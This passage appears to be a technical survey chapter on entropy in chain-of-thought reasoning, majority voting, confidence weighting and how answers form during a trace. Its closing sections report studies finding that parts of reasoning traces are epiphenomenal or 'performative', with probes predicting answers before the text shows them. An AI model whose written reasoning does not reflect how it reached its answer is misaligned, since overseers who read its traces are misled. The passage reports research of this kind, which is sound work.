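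The low-entropy tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. After "23 − 20 =", for example, the next token is almost certain. Words that connect one piece of reasoning to another, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose", had the highest average entropy. Wang and colleagues call these tokens forks, because a different word could send the reasoning in another direction. To test this, they varied the temperature separately for high-entropy tokens and for the rest. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens reduced AIME scores considerably more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the other tokens could make the output nonsensical.

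This is evidence that randomness at those positions is useful, but not that each of them is a choice between plans. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. Many of the others reflect variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the overall approach. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or only a model's uncertainty.

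Part of the difficulty is that a single entropy value mixes several choices. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate three of them: whether to write a connecting word or formatting token at all, which one to write, and what to write if the next token is content. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting, the token entropy is exactly

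H = H(s) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

where H(s) is the entropy of the choice between connective and content. Suppose the model puts half its probability on "So" and half on "9". The position has a full bit of entropy, yet 9 is the only number under consideration. When a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote its own solutions to GSM8K problems, the choice of content accounted for 62% of the average token entropy. Whether to write a connective accounted for 20%, and which one for 18%.

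A connective can still affect the answer through the text that follows it. If the model is equally likely to write "Wait" or "So" and continues identically after both, the choice adds one bit to the trace entropy and nothing to the answer entropy. If "Wait" always leads to 40 and "So" always leads to 42, the choice adds one bit to the answer entropy too. Papamichalis and Ruane prove more generally that the choice among connectives can add to the variety of answers only to the extent that later text depends on it. They also found some dependence in the distilled model, where the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. Connectives are therefore not purely decorative, but this measurement doesn't show how often a different connective would have led to a different answer.

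### Three claims about certainty

People who say that a model is certain of its answer may mean any of these:

- **The answer is certain given one trace.** Once the model has written this trace, it would almost always give the same answer, so the entropy of A given that trace is close to 0.
- **The answer is certain across traces.** If the model starts again from the question, it almost always reaches the same answer, so H(A) is close to 0.
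- **The answer is correct.** It matches the reference.

If a model is certain of its answer across traces, it is also certain given nearly every trace it is likely to write, because H(A|Z) can't be larger than H(A). The reverse doesn't hold. When four of eight traces end in 42, two in 40 and two in 44, the answer entropy is 1.5 bits, even though each trace fully determines its answer. A model can also be certain in both senses and still be wrong, as when all eight traces end in 42 but the correct answer is 44.

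Bahuguna's experiment shows how much the first two claims can differ in practice. Qwen2.5-7B answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times, writing out its reasoning before choosing a letter. Bahuguna then measured the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the letter the model wrote minus that of the most likely other letter. Some outputs gave a different answer from the most common one for the same question. On 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used, the median margin for these outputs was 20.52 nats, or odds of about 800 million to one, well above the threshold of 15 that Bahuguna had registered in advance. A later revision gives the median as at least 20.4, because the data give only a lower bound for some outputs.

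The dissenting outputs therefore had margins as large as the agreeing ones. If the disagreement came from uncertainty over the final letter, their margins should have been smaller. It more plausibly came from the traces, which led to different letters and each made its own letter almost certain. Bahuguna presents this as an inference, since the margin doesn't show when the answer became fixed.

A large margin also did not mean that the answer was right. In the original experiment, a single output from this model was correct about 34% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, 82.0% of correct outputs and 76.2% of wrong ones had margins above 10 nats, a small but detectable difference. Bahuguna found no detectable difference among outputs for the same question, where correct outputs passed 10 nats 1.4 percentage points less often than wrong ones (95% interval from 5.0 points less to 2.2 points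 more). The margin therefore helps a little in predicting which questions the model gets right, but it did not detectably help in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question. These results come from one small model that had no special training for reasoning.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how certain a model's answer is once its trace is fixed. They used a model that did have such training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They let it finish its trace, sampled several answers from that trace and computed the entropy of those answers, which averaged 0.02 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on GSM8K. They then removed the end-of-thinking marker, appended "Wait" and let the model continue, repeating this several times and sampling answers after each extension.

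| Benchmark | Average thinking tokens | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,657 (normal) | 0.02 |
| MATH-500 | 4,983 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500 | 16,109 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 385 (normal) | 0.23 |
| GSM8K | 6,136 | 2.79 |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the model was made to think longer. On GSM8K it went from 82.2% with normal thinking to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. On MATH-500 it rose 1.5 points from 83.2% with normal thinking, then fell to 78.3%. An answer the model has settled on can evidently become less stable if the model has to keep reasoning.

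The direction of the change is clearer than its size. If 78.3% of answers are correct and each question has 50 possible answers, the average answer entropy can be at most about 1.4 nats, or 2 bits. The reported 3.0 is higher than either, so it probably also includes something other than the choice of answer, such as the wording of the reply. The researchers sampled the answers from a given trace, so the low values for normal thinking, such as 0.02, don't show that a fresh trace would reach the same answer.

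Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain in accuracy is an illusion caused by greater spread. In their model, answers lie on a line. The model's answers follow one bell curve and the reward follows another, with their centres a distance d apart. If v is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

exp(−d² / 2v) / √(2πv)

This is highest when v = d². Some extra spread therefore helps a model whose typical answer is off target, because more of its answers land near the target, but too much spread lowers its accuracy. If the model is already on target, any extra spread lowers its accuracy. The formula shows how accuracy could rise without better reasoning, but it gives credit for near misses. On a mathematics problem whose answer is 42, 41 is as wrong as 400, so extra spread helps only if it makes 42 more likely. The extra text might equally have helped at first by correcting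 real errors, and only later started to do harm.

A model can reach the same answer across most traces and still be wrong. In Bahuguna's original experiment, at least three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs agreed on each of 59 questions, but the shared answer was correct on only 52.5% of them. Reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B weights with thinking switched on and off. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. The probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match was higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, rising from 0.38 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

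On the three open-ended benchmarks, the models also gave fewer distinct answers with thinking on, between 43% and 65% as many as with it off. Higher accuracy explains some of that drop, since correct answers to a problem are all the same. Accuracy also affects which problems enter the comparison of wrong answers, because a model with thinking on fails mainly on the harder ones. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both conditions had produced at least two errors. The effect remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. A reasoning model is wrong less often, but when it is wrong, it's more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. This matters for methods such as voting that treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

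### Effective entropy

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) estimates token entropy and answer entropy from 32 outputs per question. It averages token entropy over all positions in all outputs. It calculates answer entropy from how often each answer occurs, including wrong answers and counting incomplete outputs as one more answer. With 32 outputs, the estimate of answer entropy can't exceed log 32, about 3.5 nats, and it misses rare answers. Counting doesn't work for trace entropy, because 32 long traces will all be different and the estimate would be log 32 for every question. Researchers usually average −log p(z) over the sampled traces instead.

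Fu and colleagues object that neither token entropy nor trace entropy takes account of whether the output is correct. There are many more ways to be wrong than right, so a model can raise both by producing a greater variety of errors. As an alternative for use in training, they propose effective entropy, which has the same formula as trace entropy but leaves out every incorrect output:

H_eff = −Σ r(z) p(z) log p(z)

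Here r(z) is 1 if the output's final answer passes the checker and 0 if it doesn't. With eight equally likely traces, each correct trace contributes ⅛ × 3 = 0.375 bits. If 42 is correct, effective entropy is 3 bits when all eight traces end in 42 and 1.5 bits when only four do. The table compares the measures, assuming each trace is 100 tokens long.

| Measure, in bits | All eight end in 42 | Four end in 42, two in 40, two in 44 |
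|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Trace entropy, H(Z) | 3 | 3 |
| Answer entropy, H(A) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Entropy among traces that share an answer, H(Z\|A) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Effective entropy, if 42 is correct | 3 | 1.5 |

The three values in the last column are all 1.5 by coincidence. If the correct answer were 40, effective entropy would be 0.75 bits and the other values would stay the same.

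Despite its name, effective entropy isn't the entropy of the correct traces. Let q be the probability that an output is correct, and let H(Z|correct) be the entropy of the traces once we know that the answer is correct. Then, as Fu and colleagues show,

H_eff = q × H(Z|correct) − q log q

When all eight traces are correct, effective entropy is 1 × 3 + 0 = 3 bits. When four are correct, it is ½ × 2 + ½ = 1.5 bits. If the model then stops writing the four incorrect traces and the correct ones remain equally likely, it is always right and its effective entropy rises to 2 bits, although it has learned no new way to reach 42. Very different models can also have the same value. A model that is always right, using three traces with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, has an effective entropy of 1.5 bits, the same as the model that is right half the time with four correct traces.

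For long traces, effective entropy is very nearly the pass rate multiplied by the entropy of the correct traces, because the term −q log q is never more than about 0.53 bits. If the correct traces have an entropy of 134 nats, as in the rough estimate for GPQA Diamond, raising the pass rate from 30% to 60% would double effective entropy from about 41 to 81 nats with no increase in variety. Synonyms and reordered steps also count fully as variety, as long as the answer is correct. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines correctness with diversity, so they counted strategies separately, using the same number of correct traces from each model.

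## Choosing an answer by voting over many traces

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the simplest way to combine many traces. A program discards the traces, counts the final answers and returns the most common one, even if it has fewer than half the votes. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. With 40 votes per question, it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

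### What the vote estimates

In the cafeteria example, adding up the probabilities of the outputs that led to 9 gave the probability of that answer. A real model has too many possible traces to add up this way, but sampling gives an estimate. If an answer with probability p gets n of N votes, then n/N estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For an answer with probability 40%, this error is about 12 percentage points with 16 votes and 2.4 points with 400.

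As more traces are sampled, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability the model assigns it, and the winner becomes the model's most probable answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* by treating the winner of a very large sample as the most probable answer. The winners of smaller samples matched it more often as the samples grew. Voting doesn't use the correct answer, so it converges on the model's most probable answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

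Temperature changes the distribution that the vote estimates. At temperature 0, every trace is the same and voting adds nothing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature made single outputs less accurate but made the converged vote more accurate, often with the best result near T = 1. Lower temperatures worked better with fewer votes, because a small sample isn't a reliable way to identify the most probable answer when its lead is narrow.

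### Two models that are right 40% of the time

Suppose two models each give the correct answer to a question with probability 40%. The first spreads its errors over six wrong answers at 10% each. The second gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and spreads the other 15% over answers too rare to win a large vote. The table shows how often each model's vote is correct if ties are broken at random.

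| Votes | Errors spread over six answers | One wrong answer at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 74% | 44% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | about 4% |

The second model's accuracy rises slightly before it falls. A few votes are enough to stop the rare answers from winning, which helps both of the leading answers. The wrong answer's five-point lead becomes decisive only in larger samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that accuracy under voting rises steadily with the number of samples, which is true of the first model but not the second.

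Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a limit on how slowly the vote can converge. Let p₁ be the probability of the favourite, p₂ that of the runner-up, m the number of possible answers and b the number of votes. The probability that the vote returns anything other than the favourite is at most

(m − 1) × (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ᵇ

For the first model, this bound is 6 × 0.9ᵇ, which drops below 1% after 61 votes. A similar formula without the factor m − 1 gives an upper bound on the chance that a correct answer beats a more probable wrong one. For the second model, that bound is 0.9985ᵇ, which drops below 1% after about 3,100 votes. Separating the two leading answers takes more votes when their probabilities are closer.

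The pass rate doesn't determine how well voting works. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, show this with a stored set of 20 outputs, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of them, drawn at random, is right 20.5% of the time when the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer and 97.8% of the time when they all give different answers. These cases look the same in a log that records only whether each output was correct, so researchers evaluating voting need to keep the answers too.

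The format of a question also limits how many different wrong answers the traces can give. With two options, all wrong traces give the same answer, so the correct one needs more than half of the probability to win. With four options, the correct answer can win with just over 25% if the errors are evenly divided among the other three, or lose with 49% if they all fall on one. Errors on an open-ended question can scatter more widely, but many traces may still give the same wrong answer if a particular mistake is easy to make.

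### The collision index

The collision index measures how concentrated a model's errors are. It is the probability that two wrong outputs, drawn at random from those for the same question, give the same answer. If n outputs are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the earlier pass@k example, two of the eight outputs gave the correct answer, 42, and the other six gave 17, 17, 17, 9, 5 and 3. The six wrong outputs form 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. Only the three 17s match, giving 3 × 2 = 6 matching pairs, so C = 6/30 = 0.2.

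For the two invented models, the index is about 0.17 when the errors are spread over six answers and at least 0.56 when one wrong answer gets 45% of the votes. A low index doesn't guarantee a correct vote, because the outcome also depends on how many votes the correct answer gets. In the example with an index of 0.2, the wrong answer 17 still wins.

### Reasoning concentrates errors and also reduces them

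Althoubi used this index to compare the same Qwen3 weights with thinking on and off, in the experiment from the previous section. The whole study covers eight models, counting each of the two Qwen3 models twice, with thinking on and off. The others are two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two Gemma 3 models without reasoning training. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 outputs in all.

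With thinking on, the index rose in all ten comparisons, by between 0.035 and 0.431, with a median of 0.133. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, the index for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.65 to 0.77, although the model chose among the same four options both times. Several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the main evidence is that all ten were increases. If thinking had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,024, but they aren't fully independent because they involve only two sets of weights.

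More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but thinking also made errors rarer. When most of a model's outputs are correct, the correct answer wins however the errors are distributed. Althoubi therefore counted the problems where the distribution could matter, those on which fewer than half of the usable outputs were correct. The average share of such problems fell from 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with it on, a factor of 2.7. The reduction was smallest on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-8B, from 47.0% to 33.9%. It was largest on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics contest, with Qwen3-32B, where the share fell by a factor of 6.5.

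This count includes problems with no correct output, which voting cannot solve, so it overstates how many problems depend on the spread of the errors. Among problems with at least one correct output but too few for a majority, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference fits the idea that concentrated errors are harder to outvote, but there were few such problems and it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

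The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight outputs instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models gained less because they had far fewer errors to remove; voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks together, it eliminated 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning makes errors more alike, but it doesn't show that voting works worse on reasoning models overall.

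### When voting lowers accuracy

On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 outputs with that of a single output on each GPQA Diamond question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

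Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most of the questions. Suppose a model answers three questions. On the first, its most common answer is correct and appears in half of its traces. On each of the other two, the correct answer appears in 20% of traces and a wrong answer is more common. With enough votes, accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on the first question and falls from 20% to 0 on the other two, so the average rises from 30% to 33%.

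Whether this counts as harm depends on the use. A user who needs one answer to each of many questions should care about average accuracy, which voting improved slightly. The loss matters more to someone who can check answers, because voting discards the 20% of outputs that were correct. Llama's figures are also weaker evidence, since its single-output accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

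A program could avoid the losses if it could identify which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight outputs, accepted the most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voted over 64 outputs. For Qwen, this reached 36.8% accuracy with an average of 40 outputs per question, so it saved computation but did not improve on the full vote. Using the correct answers to choose the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6%. That figure is somewhat too high because the same outputs were used to choose the number and to score it, but it shows that there was room for a better rule.

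A vote over a few outputs can also be wrong where a single greedy answer is right. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five votes with one greedy answer on GSM8K and MATH-500, using two models of at most about a billion parameters, each at full and reduced numerical precision. Voting improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark, by 1.5 to 7 points, and lowered it in the other, from 12.5% to 9.5%. In all eight, it replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of the problems.

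In 80% to 90% of those reversals, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes, which is weak evidence that it is the model's most likely answer. In 42% to 67% of the reversals, the correct answer was among the five outputs but lost the vote. Yang and colleagues doubt that more votes would help, but they tested only five. More votes would identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, and the effect on accuracy would depend on how often that answer is correct.

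### When voting helps

Voting raises accuracy on a question when the correct answer is the most common one but single outputs still often miss it. If the pass rate is already near 100%, voting has little room to improve it. Many contest problems meet the conditions for voting to help current reasoning models, and the gains can be large. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured votes over 512 traces in *Deep Think with Confidence*. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured the level at which further votes stopped helping in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. In the table, HMMT is a mathematics tournament for school students, and FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of difficult science problems.

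| Model and benchmark | One output | Voting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | Fu and colleagues |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | Fu and colleagues |
| Distilled DeepSeek 8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% | Fu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% | 50.0% | Iwase and colleagues |
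| Ministral 3 14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 9.1% | 14.2% | Iwase and colleagues |

Voting raised the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by nearly ten points, but it raised the accuracy of Bahuguna's Qwen2.5-7B by less than three on the same questions. The obvious difference is that the DeepSeek model was already right 62.8% of the time before voting, so the correct answer must have been its most common answer on many more questions. Voting may still have lowered its accuracy on some questions, despite the average gain.

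Most of the benefit of voting comes from the early traces. For gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, three quarters of the gain took 45,000 tokens per problem, but reaching 99% of it took 2.5 million. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% required 511 extra traces per question and about 100 million extra tokens.

Voting can only return an answer that the model has written, however many votes there are. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models each answer 150 recent contest problems 16 times per problem. Voting gave the correct answer 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 outputs 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% interval from 32% to 56%), so even a perfect method of choosing among the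 existing answers would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

Ma and Zhang then gathered eight new results and replaced the winning answer only if at least six of them agreed on a different one. When the new results came from further reasoning by the same model, the answer hardly ever changed. When they came from programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, the rule corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Running a program adds some information that the original votes lacked, though the program can still solve the wrong problem.

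### Weighting the votes by confidence

Plain voting counts every output equally. Confidence-weighted voting gives each output a score, adds up the scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The score may come from token probabilities, from a confidence that the model states in words, or from a second model that reads the trace. *VecCISC* (2026), which proposes a version of the last method that uses less computation, states that weighted voting tends to be more accurate than plain voting on a wide range of benchmarks.

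The evidence on reasoning models is mostly less favourable to weighted voting. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations. After a statistical correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than plain voting. Even before the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

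Weighted and plain voting returned the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted answer was right 56.3% of the time. The high agreement may be partly because there were only eight votes per problem. But Fu and colleagues also found little effect with 512 votes, where weighting by average token confidence changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.4 points in 14 comparisons. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similarly small gain on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. With 16 votes, weighted voting scored 79.05% and plain voting 78.59%.

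A useful weight has to distinguish correct from wrong outputs for the same question. A score that is high on easy questions and low on hard ones may predict accuracy well across a benchmark, but it multiplies all the votes on a given question by about the same amount, so the winner stays the same. Bahuguna's margins at the answer token had this weakness.

Discarding traces has a larger effect than weighting their votes. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens and took a weighted vote among those. On HMMT 2025, this raised the distilled DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered gpt-oss-120b from 92.9% to 88.9%. They attribute such losses to traces that are confident but wrong. Althoubi didn't test discarding traces, so these gains don't contradict the negative result on weighting.

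Iwase and colleagues obtained a more informative weight by generating more text. They cut each trace three quarters of the way through, had the model write the rest again, and gave more weight to answers that came up both times. With gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, correct answers came up again 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the correct one has probability p, and only repeated answers count. The correct one then wins a large vote if

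p × 0.660 > (1 − p) × 0.223

which is true when p is above about 25%, instead of the 50% that plain voting requires. This calculation treats the two average rates as if they applied to every question. In the experiments, correct answers came up again less often on harder questions, so the real threshold will often be higher. Across 20 pairs of models and benchmarks, the method still needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to achieve nearly all of plain voting's gain.

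### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Strong agreement among outputs is, on average, a sign that the answer is right, and people often treat it as one. A common way to measure how good a sign it is uses the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Althoubi tested agreement among eight outputs from the Qwen3 models and found values of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined. Agreement was slightly less informative with thinking on, as one would expect if reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

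The relationship can disappear on questions that are too hard for the model. When Bahuguna grouped the GPQA Diamond questions by the winning answer's share of the votes, Llama-3-8B's winning answer was correct on 30.4% of the questions with the least agreement, 33.3% of those in the middle and 28.6% of those with the most. The last group had only 35 questions, so the decline means little, but accuracy shows no sign of rising with agreement, as it should if agreement were a useful signal.

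More votes can't solve this problem. If a model answers 40 in 45% of its outputs and 42 in 40%, the votes look the same whether the correct answer is 40 or 42, so no calculation based on the votes alone can determine which is correct. With enough votes, a program can prove that 40 is the answer the model gives most often, but Li and Long point out that proving it correct requires outside information, such as labelled answers. The same limit applies when developers use agreement between outputs as a training reward.

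Voting often favours a wrong answer, even on standard benchmarks. With nine traces per problem on MATH-500, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of problems. In the other failures, it never appeared. Li and Long limited each trace to 1,024 tokens, so some of these failures may have been due to unfinished solutions.

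Questions with known answers can be used to guarantee a limit on the average error rate of voting. Li and Long used 659 such questions from GSM8K to choose among votes of one, three, five and nine traces from gpt-4.1-mini. They selected five traces, with an error rate of 3.9%, and could guarantee with 95% confidence that the true rate on similar problems was below 10.9%. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong, and it may not hold for a different kind of question.

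## How the answer forms during a trace and whether it depends on the steps

Voting uses only the final answers from finished traces. Researchers studying how an answer forms also need to know what the model would have answered partway through, and they have two ways to find out.

### Getting an answer from an unfinished trace

Forced answering stops a trace after a chosen step, closes the thinking section and makes the model answer immediately. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence in turn and add "Therefore, the final answer is" with an opened box for the model to fill. A trace of 50 sentences yields 51 answers, including one with no reasoning. Some models continue reasoning in the reply when a program inserts only an end-of-thinking marker, and the opened box leaves little room for this.

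Resampling starts from the same unfinished trace but lets the model carry on. A program samples many continuations, waits for each to reach its own answer and counts the answers, which amounts to a vote held in the middle of a trace. The count estimates

pₖ(a) = p(A = a | x, z₁, …, zₖ)

This is the probability that the final answer A will be a, given the question and the first k tokens of the trace.

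The two methods can give different results at the same point because forced answering measures what the model can already answer, while resampling measures which answer it will probably reach. Suppose a model working on the cafeteria problem has written only "They used 20 for lunch, so 23 − 20 = 3." A forced answer might be 3, the only result so far, or it might be 9 if the model can add the 6 without writing it down. In either case, nearly all continuations would reach 9. On an easy problem, the resampled answer can be almost certain before the model has written any steps.

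Resampled probability and forced-answer accuracy also differ when averaged over many traces. The resampled probability pₖ(a) is the average of pₖ₊₁(a) over the possible next tokens. The probability of the correct answer can rise or fall along a single trace, but its average over all traces therefore stays at the pass rate throughout, as long as the sampling settings don't change. With a pass rate of 60%, six traces in ten might have climbed to 90% by the halfway point while the others had dropped to 15%, and the average would still be 60%. Forced-answer accuracy usually does rise on average, as it did when Carlon and colleagues interrupted Qwen3-14B at later and later points. That rise shows how much of the necessary work the model has finished, and doesn't mean that its chance of success was growing.

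Resampling takes a lot of compute. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) draws 16 continuations at every sixteenth token, so a 600-token trace has 39 points and needs 624 continuations. The compute grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more points and longer continuations from each. Forced answering takes only a few new tokens per point, so it is more practical for long traces.

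### Answer-distribution trajectories

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues call the sequence p₀, p₁, …, pₖ up to the end of the trace an answer-distribution trajectory. They classify each trace by whether its own answer was correct and whether the correct answer is dominant at different points, meaning that no other answer is more probable there.

| Kind | When the correct answer is dominant | Answer given |
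|---|---|---|
| Stable success | Throughout | Correct |
| Rescue | At the end but not at the start | Correct |
| Detour success | At the start and the end, with a gap between | Correct |
| Fragile success | Not at the end | Correct |
| Never discovered | At no point | Wrong |
| Escape | At the start but not at the end | Wrong |
| Failed rescue | Only partway through | Wrong |
| Stochastic miss | At the end | Wrong |

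Fragile successes and stochastic misses can occur because the model still draws its reply at random after the trace. In escapes and failed rescues, more reasoning led the model away from a correct answer.

Researchers often plot answer entropy along a trace instead, but entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers have them. Suppose only 40 and 42 are possible, 42 is correct, and the reply matches the dominant answer at the end. Four traces then have the same entropy curve, which starts at 0.47 bits, rises to 1 bit and returns to 0.47, because either answer can dominate at the start and either can dominate at the end.

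| Start | Middle | End | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 42 | Even split | 90% on 42 | Stable success |
| 90% on 40 | Even split | 90% on 42 | Rescue |
| 90% on 42 | Even split | 90% on 40 | Escape |
| 90% on 40 | Even split | 90% on 40 | Failed rescue |

The first and last labels follow from the researchers' rule that a tied answer counts as dominant. A program that stopped reasoning whenever entropy was low would stop all four traces at the start and be wrong about two of them.

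This also happens in practice. In a study of 16 open models on four benchmarks, different models' traces for the same question could differ in which answer was dominant and in the kind of success or failure, even when their entropy curves were close. On all seven of the study's measures, traces by one model on one benchmark also varied more than the averages for different models or benchmarks did.

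Most of these models date from 2024, and none could write more than 600 tokens, so the figures may not hold for the long traces of current reasoning models. Sixteen continuations is also a small sample. If two answers have true probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less probable one will lead in about a quarter of samples that size, so some of the recorded changes in the leading answer must be noise.

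### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to look for the point at which a model settles on its answer. Their June 2026 study tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence of the trace, they measured the model's confidence as the highest probability it gave to any first token of an answer. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence the most.

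Confidence usually rises suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b, it was mostly close to its starting or final level and seldom in between. Across 3,119 traces, the largest one-sentence rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between the two levels in every trace.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4's answer often settled after 13% to 23% of the trace's tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, gpt-oss-20b's sentences often began with words of doubt or rechecking, but the forced answer stayed the same. The researchers call the part of the trace after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

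The text before the boundary was more clearly useful. Many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces went straight from no confident answer to the final one. Others passed through at least one temporary answer, a different answer to which the model assigned some confidence before dropping it. These traces were more than twice as long, at about 688 tokens against 306. Separate traces for the same question tended to share temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 between two traces' sets, where 1 would mean identical sets. This fits Althoubi's finding that a reasoning model's wrong answers to a question often match.

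These figures apply only to a selected set of traces. The researchers dropped every trace for which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. All the remaining traces therefore contain a large rise, though it could be spread over several sentences.

To test whether the two parts of a trace differ, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

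The comparison is slightly uneven because, in the runs with errors before the boundary, the researchers also deleted everything after it, so the model had no later, intact copy of any result. In the other runs, it still had the whole correct first part. The sentence at the boundary may also be the first to state the result, in which case changing its numbers changes the answer itself. The later text can also affect the answer, since heavy corruption there changed 28% of the answers. A faulty recheck may change an answer that a correct one would have left alone.

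### Easy questions and hard ones

The boundary study leaves out the questions a model can answer at once, where the trace reflects the model's answer least. In *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace. The first was forced answering. The second was a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal values and predicts which option the model will choose. The third was to give the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which option the trace had reached, if any. They call reasoning performative when the probe or forced answering predicts the final answer well before the text shows it.

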